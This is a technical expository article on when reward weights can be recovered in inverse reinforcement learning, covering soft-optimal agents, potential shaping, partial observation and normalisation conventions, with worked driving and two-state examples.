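# Identifiability of reward parameters in inverse reinforcement learning from partially observed trajectories

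## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and what identifiable means

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward that an agent, such as a driver, a physician or a robot, is optimising from a record of what it does. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a known reward and searches for good behaviour. Control engineers call the same problem inverse optimal control. Economists face it when they estimate models of dynamic discrete choice, in which people repeatedly pick from a short list of options, taking the future into account.

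Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the machine-learning and economic traditions. The largest published application they know of is a model of travellers' route preferences at Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Even with that much data, we cannot tell whether the fitted reward is the one the travellers had if another reward would have produced the same trips.

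The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that the next state is s′. A reward r(s, a) measures how much the agent gains at that step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. A policy π(a | s) is the rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the agent passes through. The value function V(s) is the total future reward, suitably discounted, that an optimal agent expects from state s. Adding the immediate reward of an action to the value of wherever it leads gives the action's long-run worth:

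Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′.

Often the observer has a fair idea of what the agent might care about and lacks only the exchange rates. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as the example in 2004: it is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade one desideratum against another. They took the reward to be a linear combination of known features,

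r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_Kφ_K(s, a),

where each feature φ is a known function of state and action and each weight w is an unknown number. The weights are the parameters to recover.

A driver chooses each morning between two roads to the same office. The main road takes 20 minutes and has 6 potholes. The ring road takes 30 minutes and has 2. If each minute lowers her reward by w_T and each pothole lowers it by w_J, the main road's reward minus the ring road's is 10w_T − 4w_J. Everything after she arrives is the same, so this is also the difference in Q.

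### Two models of the agent

An exactly optimal agent always takes an action with the highest Q. If 10w_T − 4w_J is positive, this driver takes the main road every morning. Someone watching her learns that w_T exceeds 0.4w_J, but not by how much. The model also fits real data badly. People do different things in what looks like the same situation, and a model that allows only one best action gives the other choices a probability of zero.

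A soft-optimal agent maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, where entropy measures how random its choices are. The size of the bonus is the temperature, λ. The resulting policy is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ), summed over all actions a′,

with V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ) in place of the usual maximum. Better actions get higher probability, and no action gets zero. Suppose the main road is better by exactly 1. At a temperature of 1 the driver takes it on 73 per cent of mornings. At a temperature of 5 the figure falls to 55 per cent, and at 0.2 it rises to 99. As the temperature goes to zero, the soft-optimal agent turns into the exactly optimal one.

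For a soft-optimal agent, the logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities equals the difference in their Q values divided by λ. Choice frequencies therefore give the observer an equation, whereas an exactly optimal agent's choices give only an inequality. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, adopt the soft-optimal agent because it makes the inverse problem better posed.

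Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In their models the agent is optimal but also responds to private shocks, one per action, that the observer never sees, such as a song on the radio or a whim. When the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the agent's choices have the same probabilities as those of a soft-optimal agent. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, with matching scales, the two models imply the same Q, policy and distribution over trajectories. Rawat and Rust prefer the economic model because they see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of her own policy. Data on states and actions cannot distinguish the two models, and the choice between them does not affect which weights those data determine.

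### The inverse problem and the identified set

Given the weights, the transition probabilities and the agent model, we can compute the policy and, from it, the probability of every trajectory. We call this the forward map. An inverse problem is to recover the input of such a map from its output, which can't be done uniquely when several inputs give the same output. For example, if we know only that a + b = 10, we can't tell whether the two numbers are 3 and 7 or 4 and 6.

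The driver's weights present the same difficulty. Suppose the temperature is known to be 1, which fixes the scale of the weights (doubling the weights and the temperature together would not change her choice probabilities). An observer who finds her on the main road on 73 per cent of mornings can conclude that 10w_T − 4w_J = 1. The weights w_T = 0.1 and w_J = 0, which describe a driver indifferent to potholes, satisfy this equation, but so do 0.3 and 0.5, or 0.5 and 1. Observing more mornings at the same fork would not distinguish between these pairs.

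To define identifiability precisely, let θ be the unknown parameters and D(θ) the probability distribution of everything the observer can see when the parameters are θ. The parameters are identifiable if D(θ) = D(θ′) only when θ = θ′. The identified set of θ consists of all parameter values that produce the same distribution as θ. In the driver example, this set is a line in the plane of possible weights. If the parameters are identifiable, it is a single point. Kang points out that when two rewards give the data the same distribution, no estimator based on those data can distinguish them.

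Identifiability depends on which parts of the trajectories are observed. Weights that are identifiable from complete trajectories may not be identifiable from trajectories with gaps, because two sets of weights that produce different distributions over complete trajectories can produce the same distribution over the observed parts.

Sometimes the members of an identified set differ only in a well-understood way, and the reward is then identified up to an equivalence. For example, a surveyor who measures only differences in height recovers the height of every hill up to a common constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a precise statement of this kind for soft-optimal agents in a fixed environment. Their behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping, a family of adjustments that leave the policy unchanged, and up to changes in situations that occur with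 probability zero.

One can then adopt a normalisation, a convention that picks one member of the family, much as maps put height zero at sea level. This gives a unique answer but adds no evidence. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares criterion to select a single "canonical" reward. They describe it as a representative of the compatible rewards, and it need not be the agent's own.

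An algorithm usually returns one answer whether or not the data determine a unique one, so a lack of identifiability is easy to miss. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines inverse reinforcement learning as a search for the parameters that best explain the expert's behaviour, and warns that several reward functions may induce the same optimal policy. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point about reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than it has unknowns. A linear program will find a best candidate, but solving it does not check the conditions on the measurement matrix that determine whether the candidate is the true signal.

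### Why imitation needs less than prediction

Copying the driver at her usual fork doesn't require knowing which pair of weights is correct, because every pair in the identified set gives the same 73 per cent. The predictions differ when the environment changes. Suppose roadworks slow the main road to 30 minutes, so that the two roads take equally long and differ only in their potholes. The main road is now worse by 4w_J. The three pairs of weights above predict that she will take it on 50, 12 and 2 per cent of mornings respectively.

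Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique in economics, named after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a pattern fitted to people's past decisions will shift when the rules they face shift. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax has varied little, so there is hardly any history from which to extrapolate the effect of lowering it. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars together with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue from cars and cut carbon emissions. If another set of preferences fits the old data equally well but implies a different response to the new taxes, the data provide no basis for choosing between the two forecasts.

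### Estimation and stability

A reward parameter is identifiable if only one value fits the distribution of observable data, assuming the observer has unlimited data and so knows that distribution exactly. Estimation concerns how close the observer can get with a finite sample. Cao and colleagues separate the two problems. The observer first estimates the policy, for instance by counting how often the agent took each action in each state, and these frequencies converge to the true probabilities if every state keeps recurring. Inferring the reward from the policy is the inverse problem proper, and it remains even when the policy is known perfectly. Belomestny and colleagues bound the error in a policy estimated from one long chain of dependent observations, and the resulting error in their canonical reward. More data shrinks both errors but does not change the size of the identified set.

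An identifiable parameter can still be nearly useless in practice if its recovery is unstable, meaning that small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer. Suppose a + b = 10 and a + 1.01b = 10.05. The pair is identifiable because the only solution is a = 5 and b = 5. But if we misread the second total as 10.06, the only solution becomes a = 4 and b = 6.

Inferred rewards are prone to such instability because the formula Cao and colleagues use to reconstruct a reward contains the logarithm of the action probability, multiplied by the temperature. Mistaking a probability of 0.50 for 0.51 changes the logarithm by 0.02, but mistaking 0.01 for 0.02 changes it by 0.69. The rewards for actions an agent almost never takes are therefore the hardest to infer from its behavior.

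### Four kinds of partly observed trajectory

Theory often starts from an observer who watches every state and action over a long period. Real records fall short of that in at least four ways:

- The observer sees only a segment. A dashboard camera runs for five minutes in the middle of a journey, and the driver's choices in those minutes depend on a destination outside the recording.
- Steps in the middle are hidden. A phone loses its signal in a tunnel and reports a position on either side, and several routes could connect the two.
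- The agent saw a variable that nobody recorded. The driver brakes because the car in front brakes, and the data contain only her own speed and position.
- The agent itself saw only part of the state. In fog the driver acts on a guess about the road ahead, so her behaviour reflects her beliefs as well as her weights.

Variables that the agent sees but the dataset omits are easily confused with states hidden from the agent as well. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. In its example of an omitted variable, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the dataset doesn't record blood pressure. A conventional analysis might conclude that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the doctors are making a mistake. The data are equally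 consistent with every doctor being right.

A soft-optimal model would fit these frequencies perfectly, but the fitted reward would imply a mild general preference for B that no doctor in the example has. The preference would be worth about 1.1 times the temperature, since the natural logarithm of 75/25 is about 1.1. Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors, and ask how much missing information it would take to make the recorded actions look optimal. They say that someone with more faith in the data collection could instead treat the doctors as suboptimal.

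*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through a further complication in the braking car example. The front car's deceleration affects both the driver's action and the later distance between the cars. Even if the reward is simply proportional to this distance, standard methods are not guaranteed to produce a policy that performs as well as the driver's.

The private shocks in the economists' model are also unrecorded variables, but they are unusually harmless. They are drawn afresh at each step from a distribution that depends only on the current recorded state, and they affect the next state only through the chosen action. By contrast, a patient's blood pressure, if unrecorded, persists from one decision to the next, and a car's unrecorded braking directly changes the gap between cars. Rawat and Rust call the independence assumption restrictive and say that it is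 made for computational convenience.

### From Kalman to Ng and Russell

The question predates its study in machine learning. In their 1963 memorandum *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba asked which criterion functions would lead to a given optimal policy under given constraints, and solved some simple cases. A year later Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by observing optimal control. Cao and colleagues trace the problem from Kalman to the economics of the 1970s, where Thomas Sargent studied wages through the labour demand of firms that plan ahead. In 1987 John Rust published a dynamic choice model with random shocks that economists still build on.

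In machine learning, Stuart Russell raised the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), a three-page conference paper, and already recognised that it was ill-posed. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and offers three algorithms for choosing among them. Two assume that the whole policy is known, and the third uses a finite set of observed trajectories, which the paper treats as the more realistic case. Ng and Russell called the central difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that many different rewards each make the observed policy optimal. They used a heuristic to choose among these rewards, preferring the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

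## Why a known policy leaves the reward undetermined

Suppose we have watched an agent long enough to know its policy exactly, and we also know the transition probabilities, the discount factor and, for a soft-optimal agent, the temperature. No real record of behaviour is this good. Many different rewards would still fit the policy, and we can work out exactly which ones.

### The exactly optimal agent

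An exactly optimal agent's policy shows only which action is best in each state. The simplest reward that explains such a policy is a constant one, because if every action in every state gives the same reward, any behaviour is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent with a constant reward may therefore behave exactly like an agent with a non-constant one. An algorithm guaranteed to identify the constant reward would then get the other agent's reward wrong. Amin and Singh settle for an algorithm that gets the reward right whenever the true reward is not constant.

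Excluding constant rewards by hand would still leave many others. Cao and colleagues mention reward functions that give a positive value for the observed action and zero for any other. If that value is the same in every state, an agent that follows the observed policy receives it at every step, and no other policy can do better. We can build such a reward function for any policy that picks one action per state, so its fit is no evidence about the agent's actual reward.

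For rewards that depend only on the state, Ng and Russell worked out the complete set. In Amin and Singh's notation, a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R is the vector of state rewards, P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and P_π is the matrix under the observed policy. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to an agent that follows the observed policy. The inequality therefore requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high under the observed action as under action a.

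Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "move" takes it to the other state. If the agent always moves out of A and always stays in B, the inequalities reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A), which holds for half of the plane of possible rewards. This condition doesn't determine how much higher the reward in B is, or even rule out a tie, which is the constant reward again.

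### Every reward that fits a soft-optimal agent

A soft-optimal agent's policy reveals more about the reward than an optimal agent's does. If the same actions are available in every state, a constant reward would make a soft-optimal agent choose them all equally often, so a constant reward no longer explains every policy. Soft optimality constrains the reward with equations instead of inequalities, but Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues shows that these equations still don't determine the reward, and it describes all the rewards that satisfy them.

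We can write the soft-optimal policy as π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), because V(s) is λ times the logarithm of the sum in the original formula's denominator. Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

λ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s),

where E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state after taking action a in state s. Rearranging,

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

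We know everything on the right-hand side except V, so knowing V would give us the reward. But the policy does not constrain V. According to the theorem, for any policy that gives every action a positive probability and any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward makes that policy soft-optimal with value function v. We get this reward by substituting v for V in the formula above.

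For any v, the formula defines a reward r. If v is the value function for r, the long-run value of action a in state s is r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)], which equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s). Dividing by λ and exponentiating gives π(a | s) exp(v(s)/λ). Since the probabilities add up to 1, the sum over actions is exp(v(s)/λ), and λ times the logarithm of that sum is v(s). Therefore v satisfies the equation that defines the value function, and each action's share of the sum is π(a | s), as required.

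We must also show that no other function satisfies the same equation. If another solution exceeded v in some state, its largest excess over v could come only from excesses in later states, which are no larger and are multiplied by the discount factor γ. The largest excess would then be at most γ times itself, which is impossible for a positive number when γ is below 1. The same argument rules out a shortfall, so the two functions are equal.

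Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward consists of |S||A| numbers. The policy gives |A| probabilities in each state, but only |A| − 1 of them are independent because they add up to 1. We therefore have |S|(|A| − 1) independent equations, which leaves |S| free numbers, the values of v in each state. With 1,000 states and five actions, a perfectly known policy gives 4,000 equations for 5,000 unknowns. A longer recording makes the estimated probabilities more accurate but adds no equations.

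Fixing the number of steps does not determine the reward if the reward may change over time. Cao and colleagues show that even if the final reward is also known, we can choose v freely at every step before the end.

The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward λ log π(a | s). *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this log-policy reward, at a temperature of 1, to represent the whole family. This reward only restates the observed action frequencies, yet it fits them perfectly. It describes an agent with no reason to look ahead, because every state has the same future value. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent. Because v is arbitrary, that assumption will always fit a soft-optimal agent's policy in a single environment, so a good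 fit is no evidence that the agent is short-sighted.

### One policy, two rewards

We return to states A and B, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, but the agent now chooses "stay" and "move" equally often in both states. If we set v to 0 in both states, every reward is the logarithm of 0.5, which is about −0.693. We call this the flat reward. If we instead set v to 0 in A and 10 in B, the reward for moving from A to B is 9 lower than the reward for staying in A. We call this the toll reward.

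| State and action | Flat reward, v = (0, 0) | Toll reward, v = (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| A, move | −0.693 | −9.693 |
| B, stay | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| B, move | −0.693 | 9.307 |

The flat reward makes the agent indifferent between the two actions. Under the toll reward, staying in A is worth −0.693 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.693, and moving is worth −9.693 + 0.9 × 10 = −0.693. In B, staying is worth 0.307 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.307, and moving is worth 9.307 + 0.9 × 0 = 9.307. The two actions tie in both states, so the agent again picks each of them half the time. The state values also match the intended ones. For example, B has two actions worth 9.307 each, so its value is 9.307 + log 2 = 10.

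If we change the environment so that "move" in B leaves the agent in B, but keep the reward for each action in each state the same, the two rewards lead to different policies. Under the flat reward, the agent still chooses each action half the time. Under the toll reward, "move" in B gives 9 more than staying and leads to the same state, so the agent chooses it 99.99 per cent of the time. Since it can now collect 9.307 at almost every step, the value of B rises from 10 to about 93. In A, the agent therefore moves to B 99.97 per cent of the time, despite the toll. We could not have determined which prediction is correct with any amount of data from the original environment.

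### Immediate reward and future value

The reward is ambiguous because behaviour reveals only the sum of an action's immediate reward and its expected future value. In the example, the agent in A is indifferent between staying and moving. This could be because moving carries no extra penalty and B is no better than A, or because moving carries a penalty of 9 and B is worth 10, which is 9 after discounting. Kang similarly explains that the data show which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of that advantage comes from immediate reward.

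This is worse than not knowing a baseline. If the agent cared only about the present, γ would be zero and the reward would be λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The unknown v(s) would then cancel whenever we compared two actions in the same state. When the future matters, the comparison between actions a and b becomes

r(s, a) − r(s, b) = λ log(π(a | s)/π(b | s)) − γ(E_a[v(s′)] − E_b[v(s′)]),

where E_a and E_b are the expectations after a and after b. If the two actions lead to different places, we can usually make either one look more rewarding by choosing a suitable v. If they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, the last term vanishes and we can recover the difference in reward. That is why the driver's fork gave a clean equation for her weights: both roads lead to the same office.

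*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) has the same limit with a different kind of model. The model learns from demonstrations an "energy" for each action in each state, which is lowest for the action the expert prefers. The energy determines Q only up to an unknown number c(s) for each state, so it ranks the actions within a state correctly but does not determine how good the state is.

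Using such an energy as a reward can be risky because an arbitrary bonus for being in a state may change the best policy. Suppose we add 10 to both of B's entries in the flat reward and leave A's unchanged. The agent now gains from reaching B and faces no added penalty for going there, so it moves out of A 99.99 per cent of the time. The toll reward also raises B's value by 10, but it subtracts exactly B's discounted value from the reward for entering B. The term −γE[v(s′)] in the theorem's formula makes this subtraction.

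### What the shaping theorem covers

Adding v(s) − γE[v(s′)] to a reward is called potential shaping, and v is the potential. The idea comes from work on training agents, where designers add extra rewards to speed up learning, but the agent sometimes learns to chase those extra rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions avoid this problem. Intuitively, when there is no discounting, the extra rewards around any closed loop should add up to zero, since otherwise the agent might go round in circles to collect them (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

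With discounting, we can follow the additions along a trajectory that starts in state s₀:

[v(s₀) − γv(s₁)] + γ[v(s₁) − γv(s₂)] + γ²[v(s₂) − γv(s₃)] + …

Every term cancels except v(s₀). The agent cannot change where it started, so shaping adds the same amount to the total under every policy, and the ranking of policies does not change.

Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment. They also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, may lead to a suboptimal policy unless we assume something more about the environment.

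Their guarantee applies to rewards for whole transitions, r(s, a, s′), which can depend on where the agent ends up. This matters when the environment changes. In the altered example, suppose the shaping term depends on the state the agent reaches. A "move" in B that ends in B then gives a reward of −0.693 + 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.307, the same as staying. The agent therefore still chooses each action half the time, as it does under the flat reward. The forecasts differed earlier because we assigned the reward of 9.307 to the "move" action regardless of where it led. In the original environment, a move from B never ended in B, so we cannot tell from the data which version is right.

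If a reward depends on the next state, we can always average it over next states to get an equivalent r(s, a), but the two are equivalent only for the transition probabilities used in the average. For this reason, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lets the reward depend on the next state.

In one fixed environment, rewards beyond those covered by the shaping theorem can fit the same policy, as Cao and colleagues point out. For example, if an exactly optimal agent always moves out of A and stays in B, raising the reward for staying in B keeps both choices optimal, although no potential could produce that change. This extra freedom disappears for a soft-optimal agent, because a higher reward for staying would make it stay more often. For such an agent, two rewards produce the same policy in a fixed environment if and only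 if they differ by shaping, averaged over next states. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, long before Cao and colleagues derived it for soft-optimal agents.

### Ambiguity as a partition of rewards

How much ambiguity remains depends on what we observe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) and Skalse and Abate provide a general way to compare data sources, treating each as a function that takes a reward and returns what an observer with unlimited data would see. The function partitions the set of all possible rewards into groups of rewards that give the same data, and each group is an identified set.

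Rewards that give a soft-optimal agent the same policy can differ only by shaping or by a redistribution across next states that leaves every action's expected immediate reward the same. An exactly optimal agent's policy is consistent with a larger set of rewards. The soft-optimal agent is noisier but reveals more because its noise depends on the reward, and it makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more reward. An agent that took its best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picked at random would reveal no more than an exactly optimal one.

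Skalse and Abate also consider the Boltzmann-rational agent, which applies the soft-optimal choice formula to the Q values of an exactly optimal agent. It chooses noisily at the current step but evaluates its options as though it will choose optimally from the next step on. Its policy generally differs from that of a soft-optimal agent with the same reward, but both policies leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward.

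Even knowing the total discounted reward of every possible trajectory would not fully determine the reward function. Shaping changes each total by the potential of the starting state, so a potential that is zero in all starting states would leave every total unchanged. The totals also would not constrain the rewards for transitions that cannot happen.

In the same framework, the ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards in a group give the same result for whatever we want to compute, such as the best policy in some environment. Skalse and Abate find that it is harmless for all three kinds of agent if we use the learned reward in the environment it came from, but that this is not guaranteed in a new environment.

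So far we have assumed that the model of the agent is correct and that we know the environment. Skalse and Abate show that even mild errors in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The ambiguity described here remains even without such errors.

### Situations that never arise

Trajectories reveal the policy only in the states the agent visits, not in every state. If a state can't be reached from the starting state, we learn nothing about the rewards there. Skalse and Abate assume that every state is reachable and note that we can delete any that are not. Deleting them is fine for predicting behaviour in the same environment. But if we record a driver while a road is closed and the road later opens, we can't tell from the data whether the driver will like it.

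An exactly optimal agent may also avoid states it could reach. Amin and Singh count a reward as consistent with a trajectory if at least one complete policy is optimal for that reward and matches the agent's choices in the states it visited. We may fill in the agent's behaviour elsewhere however we like, so more rewards are consistent. The rewards in avoided states are still constrained, because the agent would have gone there if they were high enough. A soft-optimal agent gives every action a positive probability, so with enough trajectories we would see it in every state it can reach.

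*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the analysis from finite sets of states and actions to general spaces, including continuous positions and speeds, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. A change to a bounded reward has no effect on the distribution of a soft-optimal agent's trajectories exactly when it is the sum of a shaping term and a term that is nonzero only in situations that occur with probability zero. The shaping potential may vary from step to step, but it must be zero once the task is over. In a continuous space, even ordinary situations can have probability zero. If speed varies continuously, for instance, the chance of driving at exactly 50 kilometres an hour may be zero, and we could then assign any reward to that speed without affecting the data.

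The condition can also be stated in terms of the value each action would have if the agent kept its policy but received only h as its reward. The data stay the same exactly when, in every situation that arises, all the actions the agent takes have equal value.

The second part of h arises because we observe only trajectories. If we knew the agent's policy everywhere, including in states it never reaches, only the shaping term would remain. We can also tell in advance which situations the data will never include. A soft-optimal agent gives every action positive probability, so for any bounded reward, which situations have probability zero depends only on the starting conditions and the dynamics.

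If the reward is built from features, a change in the weights therefore leaves the policy unchanged exactly when the resulting change in the reward has this form. Which changes do this does not depend on the true weights. In the discounted setting, suppose the driver's reward has a feature for progress, defined as her current distance from the office minus γ times her expected distance after the action. This is a shaping term with distance as the potential. Doubling the feature's weight, setting it to zero or reversing its sign would not change how she drives.

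## The scale and zero point of a reward

Even if the chosen features leave no room for shaping, we can still multiply every weight by a positive number, and often add a constant to every reward, without changing which policies are optimal. Amin and Singh compare the first change to counting money in cents instead of dollars, and the second to background income that the agent gets for free. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that both changes preserve the optimal policies whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Conversely, they prove that if two such rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment, and neither is constant, they differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant.

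### Scale and temperature

An exactly optimal agent ranks policies by their total reward. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every total by that number, so the ranking stays the same. A driver with weights of 0.3 per minute and 0.5 per pothole therefore behaves like one with weights of 3 and 5. At best, we can learn the direction of the weight vector.

For a soft-optimal agent, multiplying the weights does change behaviour. At a temperature of 1, the first driver takes the main road on 73 per cent of mornings and the second takes it almost every morning. But multiplying the temperature by the same number cancels the effect, because every ratio Q/λ stays the same. We can therefore infer at most the weights divided by the temperature from behaviour, and we can recover their scale if we also know the temperature.

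Analysts rarely know the temperature, so they set it to 1, which means measuring reward in units of temperature. Economists do the same when they fix the spread of the private shocks. This makes it risky to compare agents. If one driver's estimated weights are 0.3 and 0.5 and another's are 0.6 and 1, the second may care twice as much about both features, or she may care the same amount and choose less randomly. Unrecorded influences on a driver's choices can also look like randomness and shrink the estimated weights.

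We can fix the spread of the shocks by convention, but fixing the shape of their distribution makes an assumption about the agent. Norets and Shimizu (2023), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, replaced the usual Gumbel shocks with a flexible mixture of Gumbel distributions. In their simulations, the standard model gave misleading results when the true shocks were not Gumbel, especially in predictions about changed conditions.

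### The zero point

Adding a constant k to every reward is the simplest case of potential shaping. If the potential v(s) is k/(1 − γ) in every state, then v(s) − γE[v(s′)] equals k everywhere. In a problem that never ends, the agent collects the extra k at every step whatever it does, so its policy stays the same. The policy also stays the same if every episode has the same number of steps.

A feature-based reward can be shifted by a constant only if some weighted sum of its features is a nonzero constant. Suppose the features are the shares of each kilometre that run through towns, through countryside and along motorways. The three shares always sum to one, so adding 5 to all three weights adds 5 to the reward for every kilometre. No amount of driving data can distinguish the new weights from the old ones.

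The constant does matter if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Suppose each minute on the road is a step and the episode ends when the driver reaches the office. With weights of 0.1 per minute and 0 per pothole, the 20-minute main road is better than the 30-minute ring road by 1, and at a temperature of 1 she takes it on 73 per cent of mornings. Adding 0.2 to the reward for every minute raises the main road's total by 4 and the ring road's by 6. The ring road is now better by 1 because each extra minute increases the total reward, and she takes the main road on only 27 per cent of mornings.

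This happens because ending the episode at the office implicitly gives every later minute a reward of zero. If the episode always ran until noon and she kept collecting the extra 0.2 at her desk, both roads would gain the same total and her choice would not change. So when episodes vary in length, we can't add a constant to every reward just to make the numbers positive.

### Three ways to fix the scale

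Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, requires a normalisation to give indistinguishable parameter values the same representative and distinguishable values different ones. For an exactly optimal agent, and ignoring any other ambiguity, two weight vectors are indistinguishable exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other.

We could make the weights sum to one, set the first weight to one, or give the weight vector a length of one. Here is what each convention does to four sets of weights:

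| True weights | Sum of one | First weight of one | Length of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −3) | (−0.5, 1.5) | (1, −3) | (0.32, −0.95) |
| (−1, 3) | (−0.5, 1.5) | (1, −3) | (−0.32, 0.95) |
| (1, −1) | impossible | (1, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1) | impossible | (0, 1) |

The weights (1, −3) sum to −2, so making them sum to one requires dividing by −2, which reverses both signs. An agent that likes the first feature and dislikes the second is then represented as having the opposite preferences. An agent that really has those opposite preferences gets the same representative, which violates Gao's second requirement.

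Weights that sum to zero cannot be rescaled to sum to one, and when the sum is near zero, a small change in the weights can produce a large change in the rescaled weights. The vector (1, −0.99) becomes (100, −99), while (1, −1.01) becomes (−100, 101), although the two agents are almost identical. The convention is safe if we know that no weight is negative and at least one is positive, as when every feature is a cost and the weights measure how much each cost matters.

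Dividing all the weights by the first one sets the first weight to 1, but this reverses the signs if that weight is negative and is impossible if it is zero. Dividing by its absolute value makes the first weight 1 or −1 and preserves the signs, but still requires that weight to be nonzero. Scaling the weight vector to length one also preserves the signs, because it divides by a positive number, and it works unless every weight is zero.

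### Where the sign comes from

If we assume that the agent prefers more reward to less, we can infer the sign of a reward weight from the agent's choices. A driver who usually takes the quicker of two equally potholed roads has a positive weight on saving time.

Some methods use only the fact that small changes to an optimal trajectory leave its total cost unchanged to first order. This is also true of a trajectory that maximises the cost. These methods, including those based on a recovery matrix, therefore determine the weights only up to a nonzero factor, which may be negative. Fixing the length of the weight vector at one then leaves two candidates, w and −w.

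One further fact is enough to choose between w and −w. We might know the sign of one nonzero weight, for example because no driver wants to burn extra fuel. We might have seen the agent choose between two options that w and −w rank in opposite order. Or we could check whether nearby trajectories have higher or lower reward under w than the observed one.

Norets and Shimizu leave the scale of the shocks free, so they set the scale by holding one coefficient at the value that the standard model gives. They call this harmless for estimation and for predictions about changed conditions, provided the coefficient's assumed sign is correct.

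### Units and importance

Under all of these conventions, the size of a weight depends on the feature's units, so it does not measure the feature's importance. If we measure time in hours instead of minutes, the driver's weights of 0.3 per minute and 0.5 per pothole become 18 per hour and 0.5 per pothole. Scaled to a length of one, the weights are (0.51, 0.86) with minutes and (0.9996, 0.03) with hours. Potholes appear to matter more than time when we use minutes and hardly at all when we use hours, though her preferences are the same.

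To compare the features, we need to know how much they vary between her options. The roads differ by 10 minutes and 4 potholes, so time contributes 3 to the comparison and potholes contribute 2. On another pair of roads, potholes could contribute more than time. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the units, but the weights then depend on which roads are in the data.

An exchange rate is easier to interpret. This driver would accept 0.6 of a pothole to save a minute or, equivalently, 36 potholes to save an hour.

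### Trouble near an excluded weight

Dividing by one weight also causes problems when that weight is close to zero. Gao calls this a coordinate singularity. As the first weight shrinks, the other normalised weights grow without limit, and distances between the normalised weight vectors stop reflecting how different the agents are. The vectors (1, 100) and (1, 200) are 100 units apart but their directions differ by only about 0.3 degrees, while (1, 0) and (1, 1) are one unit apart and their directions differ by 45 degrees.

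The convention also puts vectors on separate sheets according to the sign of the first weight, so (1, 100) and (−1, 100) are on different sheets even though they point in almost the same direction. A sequence of estimates can therefore converge in direction while the normalised weights jump between sheets or grow without bound.

Many proofs that an estimator converges assume that the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, so someone who has set the first weight to one might restrict the others to between −100 and 100. This rules out any agent whose first weight is less than a hundredth the size of another weight. Setting the first weight to one also affects standard errors, since an interval of a given width may cover a wide range of directions of the weight vector around one estimate and almost none around another.

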